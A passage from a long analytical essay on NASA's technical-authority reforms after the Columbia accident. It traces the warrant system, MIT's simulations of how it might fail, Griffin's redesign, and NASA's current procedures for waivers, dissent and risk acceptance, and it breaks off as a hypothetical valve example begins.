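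The records of these organizations are encouraging but limited evidence that dividing authority this way improves safety. The Board chose organizations with good reputations and did not look for ones that had divided authority in the same way and still failed. It acknowledged that Naval Reactors' long record also reflects its designs and relentless training. The launch figures come from a 2002 briefing that the Board's notes associate with the Aerospace Corporation itself, and the comparison does not separate the effect of independent checks from differences between the rockets. The Board gives no count of accidents before and after SUBSAFE began.

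### Doubts about the prescription

When one manager controls everything, responsibility for the result is at least clear. If a waiver granted by an outside engineer later contributes to an accident, the engineer and the manager can blame each other. In his statement to the House Committee on Science, Gehman called the old arrangement "an excellent system if one's goal is to know whom to blame", but not if the goal is safety. He added that individuals should still answer for what they did and could not use bad management or culture as an excuse.

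His reply is persuasive about the old arrangement, but it doesn't settle how to assign responsibility under the new one. The Board wanted the technical side to have a voice equal to the program manager's, so someone has to decide when the two disagree. A program's own engineers may also send every hard question to the authority and do less analysis themselves. R7.5-1 does not address this risk. A sensible precaution would be to require the program to prepare the technical case for each waiver, which the authority would then judge.

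Another doubt is whether a research agency can adopt the rules of an operating navy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board conceded that the organizations it compared with NASA differ from it in size, complexity and mission. But it argued that submarines and spacecraft both operate in hostile environments, depend on complex and dangerous systems, and do work of national importance, and that both the Navy and NASA had learned the consequences of failure.

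That answers only part of the objection. SUBSAFE's requirements are achievable, so the Navy seldom needs to waive them. A new authority at NASA would inherit thousands of waivers, along with the parts that made them necessary. It could refuse to renew the waivers and ground the fleet, or grant most of them again. But the Board insisted that the shuttle was still an experimental vehicle. If so, its engineers knew less about how it might fail than a submarine's engineers would, which is a reason to have someone without a deadline examine each waiver, even if that person approves most of them.

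The Board was wary of adding protective layers to a complicated organization because they can interact in unintended ways. R7.5-1 avoids some of this risk by moving existing powers instead of creating new reviews, although independent launch verification is an addition. Major General Kenneth Hess, another Board member, told the House Committee on Science that reorganization alone would not fix the problem, and that managers at every level would have to accept the change and lead it.

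## Giving named engineers the power to refuse: the technical warrants

In recommendation R7.5-1, the CAIB listed what an independent technical authority should control but left NASA to decide who should hold it, which took NASA more than a year. In May 2004 its chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out the details, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). That November Rex Geveden, a physicist who had been deputy director of Marshall, became chief engineer and began carrying out their plan. NASA would give the authority to individual engineers, each named to cover a particular system or subject, rather than to a new department.

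NASA called this the Independent Technical Authority and began to replace it within about a year. It is still worth studying because its rules were unusually clear about who could refuse what, and because MIT researchers looked for its weaknesses while it was new.

### How the power reached an engineer

The rules are in the July 2005 versions of two documents, the policy directive NPD 1240.4 and the procedural requirements NPR 1240.1. NPD 1240.4 defines technical authority as the "authority, responsibility, and accountability" to establish, approve and maintain technical requirements, processes and policy. The authority counts as independent if the program has no organizational or financial control over the people who exercise it.

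The Administrator delegated the authority to the chief engineer, who passed parts of it to individual engineers through *technical warrants*. A warrant belonged to the person rather than the post, so an engineer's successor presumably needed a new one. NASA wanted warrant holders with proven expertise and mature judgment.

*System warrants* covered whole vehicles or large parts of them. The shuttle had three (for the orbiter, the propulsion systems and ground operations), and the International Space Station had one. A system warrant holder approved the technical requirements for that system and any exceptions to them. *Discipline warrants* each covered a field of engineering, such as thermal analysis or nondestructive testing, and their holders set the standards for that field across the agency. System holders were supposed to call on discipline holders when a problem needed their expertise.

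No one person can follow everything that happens to an orbiter, so the warrant holders recruited *trusted agents*, engineers across the agency who collected and analyzed data for them. The warrant holders remained accountable for the decisions.

NPR 1240.1 gave each warrant holder 18 responsibilities. The most powerful was to identify every case where a product did not meet a requirement and approve any exception. Holders also had to make sure that someone had analyzed the hazards, evaluate technical alternatives, and present their position at flight readiness reviews. NASA had chosen them for their engineering judgment, but they also had a lot of administrative work, including succession planning, certification requirements for staff, and recording lessons learned.

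Warrant holders could not report to a program manager, and programs could not fund them. They and their agents charged their hours to a *service pool* at headquarters. The chief engineer set the pool's budget and a council of senior managers approved it, so a shuttle manager who disliked a ruling could not cut the engineer's pay. But the mission directorates, which ran the programs, had to provide the money, so the pool offered less protection against a whole directorate that was short of money.

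Warrant holders had equal standing with program managers only on human safety. On everything else, the manager still balanced performance, cost and schedule. If the two disagreed about whether an operation was safe and reliable, either could take the dispute to headquarters.

The safety offices kept their own role. NASA described the warrant holders' work as a first look at human safety from within engineering, and the safety offices' work as a second look to check whether programs complied with the requirements.

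### One foam request under two sets of rules

Suppose the engineers responsible for the external tank expect it to shed foam, although the requirements forbid debris that could endanger the orbiter. They cannot fix the tank before the launch date, so they ask permission to fly it as it is. (The shuttle program mostly avoided having to ask this before 2003, by closing foam anomalies or relabeling them.)

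| | Before 2003 | Under the warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case for flying | The tank project | The tank project |
| Who pays for the check on that case | The shuttle program, which buys the work from NASA's centers | The service pool, for the hours of the warrant holder and trusted agents |
| Who signs | The program manager, who chairs the program's requirements board | The warrant holder for shuttle propulsion |
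| What a refusal does | An engineer's objection is advice, and the manager may approve the request anyway | The requirement stands until the program meets it or headquarters settles the dispute |

Under the old rules, the program made the whole decision itself. Its manager weighed the tank project's argument against a launch date that the manager was also responsible for. The headquarters safety office gave its view only later, on the Certificate of Flight Readiness. Warwick quotes CAIB member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

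Under the warrants, the request would go first to the warrant holder for propulsion, since the tank is part of that system. That holder would ask trusted agents for test data and consult discipline holders about the foam. The orbiter's warrant holder would also need to be involved, because the foam would hit the orbiter. Under NPR 1240.1, warrant holders were to work with one another, but someone still needs to take the lead when a problem crosses from one system to another.

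If the propulsion warrant holder agreed, the exception would carry that engineer's name. If the holder refused, nobody inside the program could excuse the tank from the requirement. The manager could change the hardware, come back with better evidence, or appeal to headquarters. An appeal could succeed because the engineer's authority came from the Administrator, who could overrule the refusal.

The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had to show that it was damaged before anyone would help them find out whether it was. The warrants reverse that burden. A warrant holder who didn't know whether the foam was dangerous could decline to sign, and the program would then have to supply the missing evidence. In a transcript published by the Department of Energy, a speaker explaining the accident board's reasoning suggests that more detailed analysis of the left bipod foam might have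 revealed how serious the problem was. The warrants would have given the program a strong reason to do that analysis.

The restriction to human safety leaves a gap. People in the shuttle program had once called foam a "turnaround" issue, which made it a matter of cost and schedule, and those belong to the program manager. A program that kept using this label could have argued that the warrant holder's equal standing didn't apply. Anyone who copies the restriction should also decide who classifies a disputed problem. Giving that job to the technical side is safer, since otherwise the manager can narrow the engineer's authority by relabeling the problem.

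### The months before Discovery flew

On 7 April 2005 NASA moved the shuttle Discovery to its launch pad for the first flight since Columbia, then planned for 15 May. Government Executive's *Risky Business*, a profile of Geveden from that spring, reports that he had delegated his authority to 44 people, who could make decisions without his consent. He had also authorized 29 shuttle experts to approve waivers on his behalf, though it isn't clear whether they were among the 44. About 300 requests for waivers and other deviations still needed a signature from him or one of the 29.

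The article compares these 300 requests, which were still waiting for an answer, with 6,000 waivers "associated with Columbia", which appear to be a total built up over years. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether NASA was granting fewer waivers than before, although it makes the reform look like a dramatic success.

Geveden saw accepting some risks as part of his job. "You can't drive risk to zero," he said, and he thought the danger lay in accepting a risk without knowing about it or evaluating it properly. He wanted to bring a "dispassionate view" to decisions about flight. He also said that some people saw the new authority as a test of whether NASA could change its balance of power, and that engineers felt it was putting them back on an equal footing with project management. According to the article, even the least influential employee could now reach him with at most two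 complaints.

Shuttle managers praised the warrant holders in public. Wayne Hale, who by then chaired the Mission Management Team, said they were giving the program "a serious independent engineering evaluation" that would help keep its management on track. In private, some people complained about how long the evaluations were taking. Government Executive does not name them, so it is hard to know how widespread the complaint was. NASA had reason to hurry, because it had to retire the shuttle by 2010 and had up to 28 more missions to fly before then to finish the space station.

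Geveden could make a shuttle launch over his objection difficult and conspicuous, but he could not be sure of stopping it. He held his authority by delegation from the Administrator, and a safety dispute could go to headquarters for a ruling. The article's claim that the shuttle would not fly without his signature on the flight readiness certificate was probably true ordinarily, but the rules did not guarantee it.

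NASA's list of its reforms that spring, printed in Government Executive's *Management Makeover*, includes an "independently funded authority" to enforce technical requirements and verify launch readiness. It is unclear how much funding the authority had. The $45 million that Government Executive reported in 2004 was the budget of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a separate body that the magazine warned readers not to confuse with the authority. The warrants' budget would be useful to know because a shortage of resources was one of the things that could make the authority collapse in the MIT team's simulations.

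### 250 ways to go wrong

NASA was planning to assess the new authority and asked the MIT researchers to work out what to measure. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor who specializes in system safety, led the group. To study the Columbia accident, her team had already built a computer model of safety decisions in the shuttle program. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes how they adapted it. The chief engineer's office, which ran the warrants, paid for part of the research.

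Leveson's method treats safety as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature with a thermostat. People in an organization set limits, watch what happens and make corrections. An accident can follow when somebody fails to act, acts too late, or has a false picture of the situation. A mission manager who believes foam is only a maintenance issue has a false picture, even if all the equipment works as designed.

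The researchers began by naming the hazard that the authority was meant to control, which was poor decisions by engineers and managers leading to an accident. They then set out four requirements for preventing it:

- Safety comes first in technical decisions.
- Highly qualified experts make the decisions that affect safety, with broad participation from the workforce.
- Safety analyses are available from the earliest design work onward.
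- Engineers have ways to raise concerns, and NASA has a process for resolving them.

Next they used NASA's plan for the new authority to model who was responsible for what in the agency's human spaceflight program. They traced each requirement to the people who were supposed to enforce it. They found some requirements that nobody had been assigned to enforce, and some overlapping responsibilities that could lead to conflict.

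For each responsibility, the analysts asked how the authority might fail. It could approve something unsafe, or forbid something safe and lose NASA's support by being too conservative. It could take so long that its decisions had little effect. It could also decide well without changing how anyone designed, built or operated the spacecraft. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this step with the chief engineer's responsibility for technical standards. The chief engineer might never write a standard, or might write an inadequate one. A good standard might weaken as people under pressure changed it, or become outdated because nobody updated it.

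The exercise produced a list of 250 risks, most of which the researchers thought were important and hard to dismiss. They sorted the risks into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns, and those that NASA's normal processes could handle.

The count of 250 does not measure how good the warrants are. The method generates several possible failures for each responsibility, so a detailed plan produces a long list regardless of how likely the failures are. The team also gives no equivalent count for the arrangement before 2003. The list is more useful as a checklist. Its second and third categories of failure deserve particular attention from anyone designing an authority, because weakness is the more obvious risk, and this authority could also lose its power by being slow or by refusing too much.

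### Running the authority 200 times

The team used *system dynamics* to simulate how the risks affect one another over the years, which a list of risks does not show. In this kind of simulation, each quantity changes at a rate that depends on the current values of the others, and a computer adds up the changes over time. Some connections form *reinforcing loops*, where a change leads to more change in the same direction, and others form *balancing loops*, which counteract a change.

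In the team's simplest diagram of the Columbia accident, successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more. Fixing problems makes people complacent, so they cut back on safety work. Accidents usually take years to follow, and the cuts seem harmless in the meantime, which encourages more of them. The researchers concluded that a program needs the closest examination when it seems to be going well.

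Their larger model covered safety decisions in the shuttle program in more detail. In an early test, they represented the new authority by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for the people making safety decisions. Risk in the model fell substantially, which isn't very surprising, since they had assumed many of the benefits the authority was supposed to bring.

The next version had nine parts. Eight covered matters such as staffing, launch rate, the aging of the shuttles and how NASA learned from incidents. The ninth was the authority itself, which could gain or lose strength. For example, its influence affected whether it could recruit good engineers, and its workload affected the quality of its investigations. The researchers ran this version 200 times, randomly varying the settings that described the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction.

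The authority succeeded in more than 75 percent of the runs. Its effectiveness and credibility rose quickly to their maximum, then declined slowly as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. The decline leveled off, and risk stayed low for a long time.

In the other runs the authority also rose quickly but then collapsed, for example because it had too few resources or no power to affect operational decisions. Once its credibility fell past a tipping point, the decline reinforced itself and accidents became frequent. NASA then put more resources into safety analysis, but the authority had lost too much credibility to use them well. Its overwhelmed staff began granting many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

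The 75 percent is the share of successes among the combinations of settings that the researchers chose, not an estimate of the chance that the warrants would succeed at NASA. A different starting point or a wider range could have produced a different share. The two kinds of outcome are more useful, because they suggest that modest differences in resources or influence at the start can lead to very different endings. But this finding also depends on the loops the researchers put in the model, which they based on their experience of NASA, informal interviews, accident reports and NASA's own plan.

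A serious accident interrupts the successful runs around month 850. Dulac and colleagues originally connected it with aging vehicles and infrastructure, but in their 2007 account they explain that they inserted an incident near the end of each simulation. The accident therefore isn't evidence that even a good authority eventually fails. Month 850 is also about 71 years into the simulation, and NASA intended to retire the vehicle within five years.

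These results were hardly tested in practice. By the summer of 2005 NASA was changing so fast that the model, based on a plan from March, already needed updating. The NASA Office of Inspector General also reviewed the plan that summer, in *Risks Associated with NASA's Plan for Technical Authority* (2005). Discovery flew in July, and Christopher Scolese was heading the authority when SpaceNews reported on the agency later that year. By 2006 NASA was moving the power into its engineering organization.

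The warrants ended because a new Administrator chose a different design, so their end doesn't confirm the simulated collapse. It also means nobody could observe whether they would have succeeded in the long run. Hale's praise doesn't show which outcome was more likely, because the authority's credibility rose at first in the failed runs too. The backlog and the grumbling resemble the delays on the team's list of risks, but a new authority examining a shuttle before its first flight in more than two years would be likely to have a long queue anyway. NASA never lost another shuttle, but the warrants were in full force for only the first of the remaining flights, so they explain little of that record.

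### Early signs of decay

The researchers' advice on what to watch can be useful even without a precise forecast. They distinguished *leading indicators*, which give warning while there is still time to act, from *lagging indicators*, which become clear only after risk has risen.

Waivers were a lagging indicator in the simulated collapse. They accumulated noticeably only once risk was already rising fast. An organization that watches only the number of waivers it grants may therefore be reassured for too long.

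The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner. At first the authority's staff kept up by working faster. As the number kept growing, they cut corners, and their weaker investigations led to less effective repairs. Eventually they could not deal with every case in time, and the growing backlog further reduced their capacity to clear it. The researchers took this bottleneck as an argument for spreading technical decisions among more people. They called the number of open investigations a leading indicator, but in the graph from their 2007 account it rises at the same time as risk, so it may give less warning than the term suggests.

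Warrant holders might also have few open cases because nobody was telling them about problems. Dulac and colleagues suggested checking for this against an independent source, such as NASA's problem-reporting database. That would have helped only if NASA first filled the gaps that the CAIB had found in the database.

The researchers thought the health of the authority might be the earliest warning. They couldn't measure its credibility directly, so they proposed watching whether it could keep recruiting the best engineers. People inside an organization know which assignments carry prestige, so if respected engineers stop applying to be warrant holders or trusted agents, or leave soon after they start, they have probably noticed that the authority is losing influence. NASA could have tracked applications and turnover without any simulation, as could most other organizations.

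The analysis also exposed a weakness in the original design. Warrant holders had their own budget and management chain, but their trusted agents, who split their time between a warrant holder and a project, did not have the same protection. The service pool paid for the hours an agent spent on the warrant holder's questions, but the agent still had project work to finish, and the two could conflict. Much of the safety analysis also came from employees and contractors outside the authority. A warrant holder who was free to refuse a waiver could therefore still sign it because the people supplying the facts were too busy, or too close to the project, to notice a problem.

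## Moving the authority into the engineering line: the 2005 redesign

Michael Griffin became NASA's Administrator in April 2005, while the warrant holders were still working through the waivers for Discovery's flight. He had a doctorate in aerospace engineering and had been NASA's chief engineer in the early 1990s. Lambright (2009), in *Launching a New Mission*, describes him as blunt, impatient, and wanting data before he made a technical choice.

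Discovery flew in July and lost foam again. Over the following months Griffin and his new chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, began to phase out the warrants and give technical authority to the engineering departments that NASA's centers already had. Scolese replaced Rex Geveden, who had run the warrants. Geveden had moved up to associate administrator, and in September Griffin gave his old job to Scolese, the deputy director of Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, according to Energy Daily's *NASA Names Scolese New Chief Engineer* (2005).

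The two designs overlapped for a while. *SOFIA's Engineer Contradicts Claims by Griffin and Cleave* (Cowing, 2006) quotes a memo to Scolese from the chief engineer of SOFIA, an airborne telescope. He says he is also the program's system warrant holder "under the current implementation of the iTA" (Independent Technical Authority). He therefore still held the old design's title of warrant holder while serving as chief engineer, which was in effect a title from the new design.

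### What replaced the warrants

A NASA program such as the shuttle consists of projects, such as the external tank, which may be at different centers. For a project, the chief engineer in Washington delegates authority to the center's director, who passes it on to people in the center's engineering organization. The project deals mainly with one of them, its *project chief engineer*. For a program, the chief engineer in Washington delegates authority directly to the center's engineering director. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, this keeps center directors from having to settle disputes between their own center and another.

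The project chief engineer sits on the boards that decide on changes to the project. Managers in the center's engineering organization sign the engineer's performance appraisal, and funding for the post comes from outside the project. Before giving the project a formal ruling, the engineer must consult the center's lead engineer for the relevant discipline, because the ruling has to reflect the view of the center's engineers and not just a personal opinion. The centers' safety offices received similar authority over requirements in their own fields, such as reliability and quality, and can waive those requirements.

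NASA still needed people to look after each engineering discipline across its centers, so it created *Technical Fellows*, senior specialists who help maintain agency-wide standards, run workshops and advise the chief engineer. The plan in 2006 covered 24 disciplines, from propulsion to human factors. Candidates needed an advanced degree, technical publications and a record of leadership, and NASA intended to pay the most senior fellows as much as its executives. The fellows took over some of the discipline warrant holders' work but have no technical authority. They can tell a project that its analysis is wrong, but only someone in the engineering line can refuse it a waiver.

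### Griffin's division of labor

On 19 April 2006 Griffin explained the new arrangement in an e-mail to NASA's executives. He started with three limits that a program manager may not change: the law sets the program's funding, a technical authority outside the program sets the requirements for safe operation, and outside factors such as treaties and contracts set the schedule. The manager can adjust money, mission content and dates only within those limits, and other people check the result. Griffin said this was why the comptroller, the inspector general, the technical authority and the safety organization are not in the manager's chain of command.

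Before a flight, three parties each certify something different:

- The technical authority certifies that the requirements will support safe operation.
- The program manager certifies that the program has met the requirements.
- The safety organization certifies that the manager has complied with them.

If this separation had existed before the Columbia accident, the program would have had to ask openly for a waiver to fly with the foam problem. A technical authority could have certified the rule that the external tank must not shed dangerous debris, because the rule was sound. But the program manager could not honestly have certified that the tank met it, and the safety organization would have had a duty to point that out. The arrangement is weaker against a danger that no requirement covers, because all three parties can then sign in good faith.

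Griffin also counted the schedule among the fixed requirements. He may have meant only dates set by law or contract, but a manager in 2002 could easily have treated the Node 2 launch date as fixed too and looked elsewhere for the missing time, as NASA's managers did.

Some people at the centers concluded that they now owned every requirement, including those for what a mission should achieve. Griffin wrote again on 8 May to correct them. He explained that technical and program requirements come together only in the "A-Suite", the Administrator's office. Engineering managers could tell a program manager that a decision about performance was wrong, and the program manager should listen. But the program manager and the mission directorate made the final decision unless the Administrator's office overruled them, which Griffin said would be "a big deal".

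In *The Role of Governance*, an article for a NASA magazine, Griffin defended keeping the chains separate. He argued that program managers want to finish within cost and schedule, while engineers want to do things perfectly whatever the cost. Without separate chains, he thought, one of these aims would always dominate, and either the project or the institution would suffer.

Griffin's rule makes one person the final judge of technical disputes and also the official who answers to the White House and Congress for the schedule. Disputes under the warrants could already end at headquarters, but Griffin stated the arrangement much more plainly. Within two months, he used this power to launch Discovery over two no-go votes.

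### The two designs compared

| | Warrants | Engineering line |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A headquarters service pool pays for the hours of warrant holders and their agents | Money from outside the program pays the technical authorities, and the program pays its working engineers |
| Reporting line | From the warrant holder to the chief engineer | Through the engineering organization and center director for projects, and from the engineering director to the chief engineer for programs |
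| Ownership of requirements | A named engineer | The organization that set the requirement |
| Depth of expertise | One recognized expert for each system or discipline, helped by agents at the centers | The center's whole engineering organization, with advice from Technical Fellows |
| Who decides | The warrant holder has equal standing with the manager on human safety only, and headquarters settles disputes | The technical side rules on its own requirements, the program decides the rest, and the Administrator hears the last appeal |

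### The case for the change

The warrant holders formed a *virtual organization*, with no department of their own, and relied on part-time agents for information. Each center's engineering director remained responsible for the engineers who did the work. If an analysis was late or a standard turned out to be wrong, the warrant holder and the director could each blame the other. Under the new design, the department that does the technical work is also responsible for the requirements, and it keeps its authority when a respected engineer retires.

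Griffin had a broader reason to strengthen these departments. NASA was about to develop new spacecraft for the Moon, and he wanted the agency's own engineers to be "clearly responsible and accountable" for the design of whole systems, which he thought would drive them toward excellence. That plan would have been a poor fit for an engineering department that only supplied staff to programs while outsiders with warrants made the important technical decisions.

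The redesigned authority also applies to all of NASA's space flight programs and projects, whereas the warrants applied to programs where human safety was at stake. A program could have avoided the warrants by calling foam a "turnaround" issue. The wider scope makes that harder, and the program now needs the technical side's agreement to depart from a technical requirement, whatever it calls the problem.

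### The case against it

Center directors depend on programs for work, and by 2005 this dependence had become serious. In November of that year, Griffin told Congress that NASA had more than 2,000 civil servants without program-funded jobs when he arrived (House Committee on Science, *Status of NASA's Programs*, 2006). He had reduced the number to about 950, and anyone still without one the following June would face a layoff. NASA also expected its mission directorates, which run the programs, to help by assigning work to the centers.

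A center director with idle engineers has a strong reason to stay on good terms with those directorates, and the redesign put that director between the chief engineer and the people who rule on a project's waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to avoid this kind of dependence when it asked for funding from headquarters, though the arrangement doesn't show that any director softened a ruling to win work. NASA removed some of the problem by sending program-level authority around the center director, but it was concerned with conflicts between centers, not with conflict between a director's judgment and the center's income.

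The redesign also left the working engineers on the program's payroll. They do the detailed analysis, so a project chief engineer with a protected salary may still base decisions on facts from people the program pays. The MIT researchers had seen the same weakness in the trusted agents.

R7.5-1's ban on responsibility for schedule and cost is also hard to reconcile with NASA's practice of letting some project chief engineers also serve as systems engineering managers. NASA then found that its new rules didn't explicitly prevent someone with both jobs from being given the power to waive agency or center requirements. It prohibited this and required the chief engineer in Washington to approve each double appointment.

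A program manager will find it harder to dismiss an official with a duty to speak for the engineering community than a single engineer. But the Johnson engineers who discussed Columbia's foam strike during the flight got it wrong, and an official who had to present their shared view would have passed on the mistake. Griffin did not want the hierarchy to block bad news, and in a 2008 message to employees, excerpted by SpaceNews, he wrote that information in a healthy organization moves "up, down, and sideways".

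The redesign probably made each ruling better informed technically but less independent. The value of that trade depends mostly on how the engineering department is funded. If its budget is secure whether or not the product ships, the department is a good place for the authority, and a separate network of experts adds confusion for little benefit. NASA's centers did not have that security in 2005. An organization in similar circumstances could still use its engineering department, but it should first fund the people who do the analysis, as well as the person who signs.

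### Reactions in Congress and outside NASA

Congress seems to have paid little attention to the end of the warrants. Sherwood Boehlert had helped persuade the CAIB to demand a plan for the reform. At the November 2005 hearing, he asked Griffin about a minority report by several members of the Return to Flight Task Group, the outside body that checked whether NASA had carried out the recommendations due before the next launch. They had written that NASA still had not learned the lessons of the past. Griffin said their report "rang true". He added that he had reorganized NASA's engineering and program structure to get independent technical excellence, and had made proven technical excellence a condition for senior management jobs. Boehlert complimented him on the answer and gave the floor to the next member. The House Committee on Science sorted that day's discussion under 22 headings, none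 of which is technical authority.

The task group as a whole had found that NASA met all but three of the 15 recommendations it checked. The three concerned debris from the tank, the strength of the orbiter, and inspection and repair in orbit, so the group had accepted NASA's plan for an independent authority, which at the time meant the warrants. The group published its final report in August 2005, but NASA still changed the design afterward. Only months after the report, Griffin told Congress that he had reorganized.

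The closest outside observer was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which has advised NASA on safety since 1968. In April 2005 the panel told Griffin, in its *ASAP 1st Quarterly 2005*, that its members had attended a workshop for warrant holders. Griffin later asked the panel for advice on technical authority. According to Aviation Week's *ASAP chair sees NASA ITA progress*, the panel's chairman, Joseph Dyer, said he was pleased with recent progress on the independent authority, which had been a major concern of the panel since 2004. The article is undated, so he may have been referring to either design.

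The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) lists the new governance model among several improvements under Griffin that had made NASA safer. It also describes lively discussions at shuttle meetings where people welcomed dissent. The panel worried that the gains might not outlast Griffin and urged NASA to make them permanent. Its praise is some evidence that the redesign did no obvious harm, but the panel was judging Griffin's leadership as a whole and did not compare his design with the warrants.

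### How much of R7.5-1 survived

NASA's technical authority only partly implements the Board's recommendation R7.5-1, although NASA says it implements the recommendation. Offices outside the programs still set the technical standards, as the Board wanted. The technical side keeps some power over waivers, since a program needs its agreement to depart from those standards, but the program can drop requirements it set for itself. Three certifications by different parties replaced the independent check on launch readiness, and the Administrator makes the final decision. The people who hold the authority are still paid from outside the program, but the new rules do not require the money to come directly from headquarters.

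Griffin's three certifications do not cover the other five functions: trend analysis, ownership of hazard reports and failure analyses, analysis of hazards across the whole vehicle, recertification, and the decision about what counts as an anomaly. The safety offices' requirements for system safety and risk management cover some of this work. The decision about anomalies is probably the most serious omission, given how the shuttle program had handled its foam losses.

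## Taking a disputed risk from first objection to final signature

NASA still uses the arrangement that Griffin introduced, but it has since described in more detail what happens when an engineer and a program manager disagree about a risk. The *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook*, NPD 1000.0C (NASA, 2020; revised December 2023), sets out the principles. *NASA Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*, an interim text of NPR 7120.5F (NASA, 2024), gives the procedure. Spacecraft that carry people must also meet the 2017 human-rating requirements, NPR 8705.2C.

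The last listed expiry dates for these documents have all passed, so it is best to check NASA's online directives library before relying on a particular clause. A 2024 NASA list gives July 2024 as the expiry date for the human-rating requirements, and a later list gives June 2025 for the governance handbook. NASA extended the interim text to 31 January 2026 while its replacement, NPR 7120.5G, awaited approval.

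### The program's line and the three technical authorities

*Programmatic authority* belongs to the mission directorates and their program and project managers, who set a mission's goals, budget and schedule. The head of the directorate approves launch readiness. Each of the three branches of technical authority reaches from headquarters down to individual programs.

| | Engineering | Safety and mission assurance | Health and medical |
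|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Chief engineer | Chief of safety and mission assurance | Chief health and medical officer |
| Center | Engineering director, whom the center director appoints with the chief engineer's approval | Safety director, whom the center director appoints with the safety chief's approval | People to whom the chief health and medical officer delegates authority |
| Program | Program chief engineer, whom the center director appoints with the chief engineer's approval | Chief safety and mission assurance officer, whom the center's safety director appoints after consulting the safety chief | A person with delegated medical authority |

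Each appointment is part of a formal delegation traceable to the Administrator. As in Griffin's design, the money for these posts comes from outside the programs, and the people who hold them sit on the programs' control boards, so they should hear about most problems before anyone needs to escalate them.

NASA changed the top of both lines in 2026. Until then, the chief engineer, the safety chief and the heads of the mission directorates all came under the associate administrator, in effect the agency's chief operating officer. On 22 May, NASA announced that the directorates would report directly to the Administrator (*NASA Announces Realignment to Accelerate Mission Delivery*, 2026). The associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, now also serves as chief engineer. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reports that NASA also merged its two human spaceflight directorates,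 putting the development and operation of crewed spacecraft under one manager.

This separates the reporting lines more clearly, because they now meet at the Administrator instead of one level lower, at the associate administrator. But the 2024 rules make the associate administrator responsible for approving the cost and schedule of major programs. If Kshatriya keeps that job, he may have to rule as an engineer on risks in programs whose schedules he approved. Those rules also route the safety chief's authority through the associate administrator. Unless NASA has changed that too, the engineering and safety authorities are less independent of each other than they look.

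### From a missed requirement to an accepted risk

When a program cannot meet a requirement, it must first find out who set it. If the requirement is irrelevant to the hardware, the organization responsible for it can rule it non-applicable. A project's chief engineer can do this for an engineering requirement, and the project then needs no waiver.

Otherwise the program asks for *tailoring*, NASA's term for adjusting a requirement or granting relief from it. The request is a *deviation* if it comes before the requirement is under formal change control at the level that has to meet it, and a *waiver* if it comes later. NASA considers tailoring a normal part of setting requirements and prefers to handle requests early, while the design is still taking shape.

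The program must give its reasons, evaluate the risk, supply supporting evidence and notify the next level of management. The organization that set the requirement then decides, after consulting the others who helped set it and getting the agreement of those with a substantial interest. Higher-level managers can overrule the decision.

A waiver only settles whether the program must meet the requirement. If safety or the success of the mission is at stake, NASA also wants an explicit decision about the remaining risk, and different people have to agree to it for different reasons:

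- **Concurrence.** The responsible technical authorities judge the case on its technical merits. Under the governance handbook, concurring includes agreeing that the risk is acceptable, so an engineer can't sign merely to confirm that the calculations are right. If the risk is to people or valuable hardware, the relevant safety organization must agree as well.
- **Consent.** If human safety is at stake, the people who will take the risk must formally agree to take it. An official spokesperson can do this for them, together with the managers above them.
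- **Acceptance.** The responsible program, project or operations manager formally accepts the risk.

Anyone on the team who disagrees with a decision can either say so but fully support it anyway, or raise a formal dissent, which they must specifically ask to have recorded. When there is time, both sides write a joint memorandum with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that also hears about it. In an emergency, they can present the case orally and write it up afterward.

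When a program manager and a technical authority disagree, their superiors try to settle the dispute together. If they can't, it goes up another level, and the last appeal is to the Administrator. A center director who wants a quick answer can ask for a faster route to the top. NASA added this route in 2020, when it renamed the process, which had been called "dissenting opinion." Management must record its decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal.

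### Whether a technical authority can block a launch

A technical authority can delay a launch but cannot block it permanently if the Administrator wants to go ahead. The effect of a refusal depends on what the authority refuses to approve.

Refusing a waiver leaves the requirement in force, and the refusal doesn't expire. Under NASA policy, programs must comply with every requirement unless someone formally grants relief, so the vehicle isn't ready to fly until the program fixes the hardware or a higher official reverses the refusal.

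A decision on a remaining risk is incomplete without the required concurrence. But, as under the 2007 rules, a manager who thinks it is in the program's best interest may proceed "at risk" while the dispute continues. NASA wants disputes resolved before anyone acts on the decision "whenever possible", but it sets no deadline for resolving them.

The permission to proceed during a dispute makes sense for work that the program can undo. Managers who keep preparing the rocket lose only time and money if the ruling goes against them, but a later ruling cannot undo a launch. NASA's section on technical authority has no explicit exception for launches, though other checks make it unlikely that a manager could launch alone during a dispute. The head of the mission directorate must approve launch readiness, center directors certify the work as part of launch approval, and the chiefs of engineering,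 safety and health jointly chair a Safety and Mission Success Review. An organization copying these rules should still state explicitly that nobody may take an irreversible step while a dissent about that step is open.

If neither side of a dispute gives way, only the Administrator can settle it, as the Administrator did before Discovery's launch in July 2006. But if the center's engineering director disagrees with the program's chief engineer, the technical side may withdraw its objection before anyone at headquarters has considered it.

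A crew's refusal to consent may be harder to override than an engineer's refusal, because the permission to proceed at risk covers disputes between a manager and a technical authority and does not mention missing consent. But a spokesperson and the crew's managers can consent on the crew's behalf, so the consent rule does not clearly give each astronaut a personal veto.

### A hypothetical case: two valves with the same seal

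NASA programs commonly score a risk on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and consequence. The case here and the bands of its grid are invented, but the example shows how two competent groups can get different scores from the same data.

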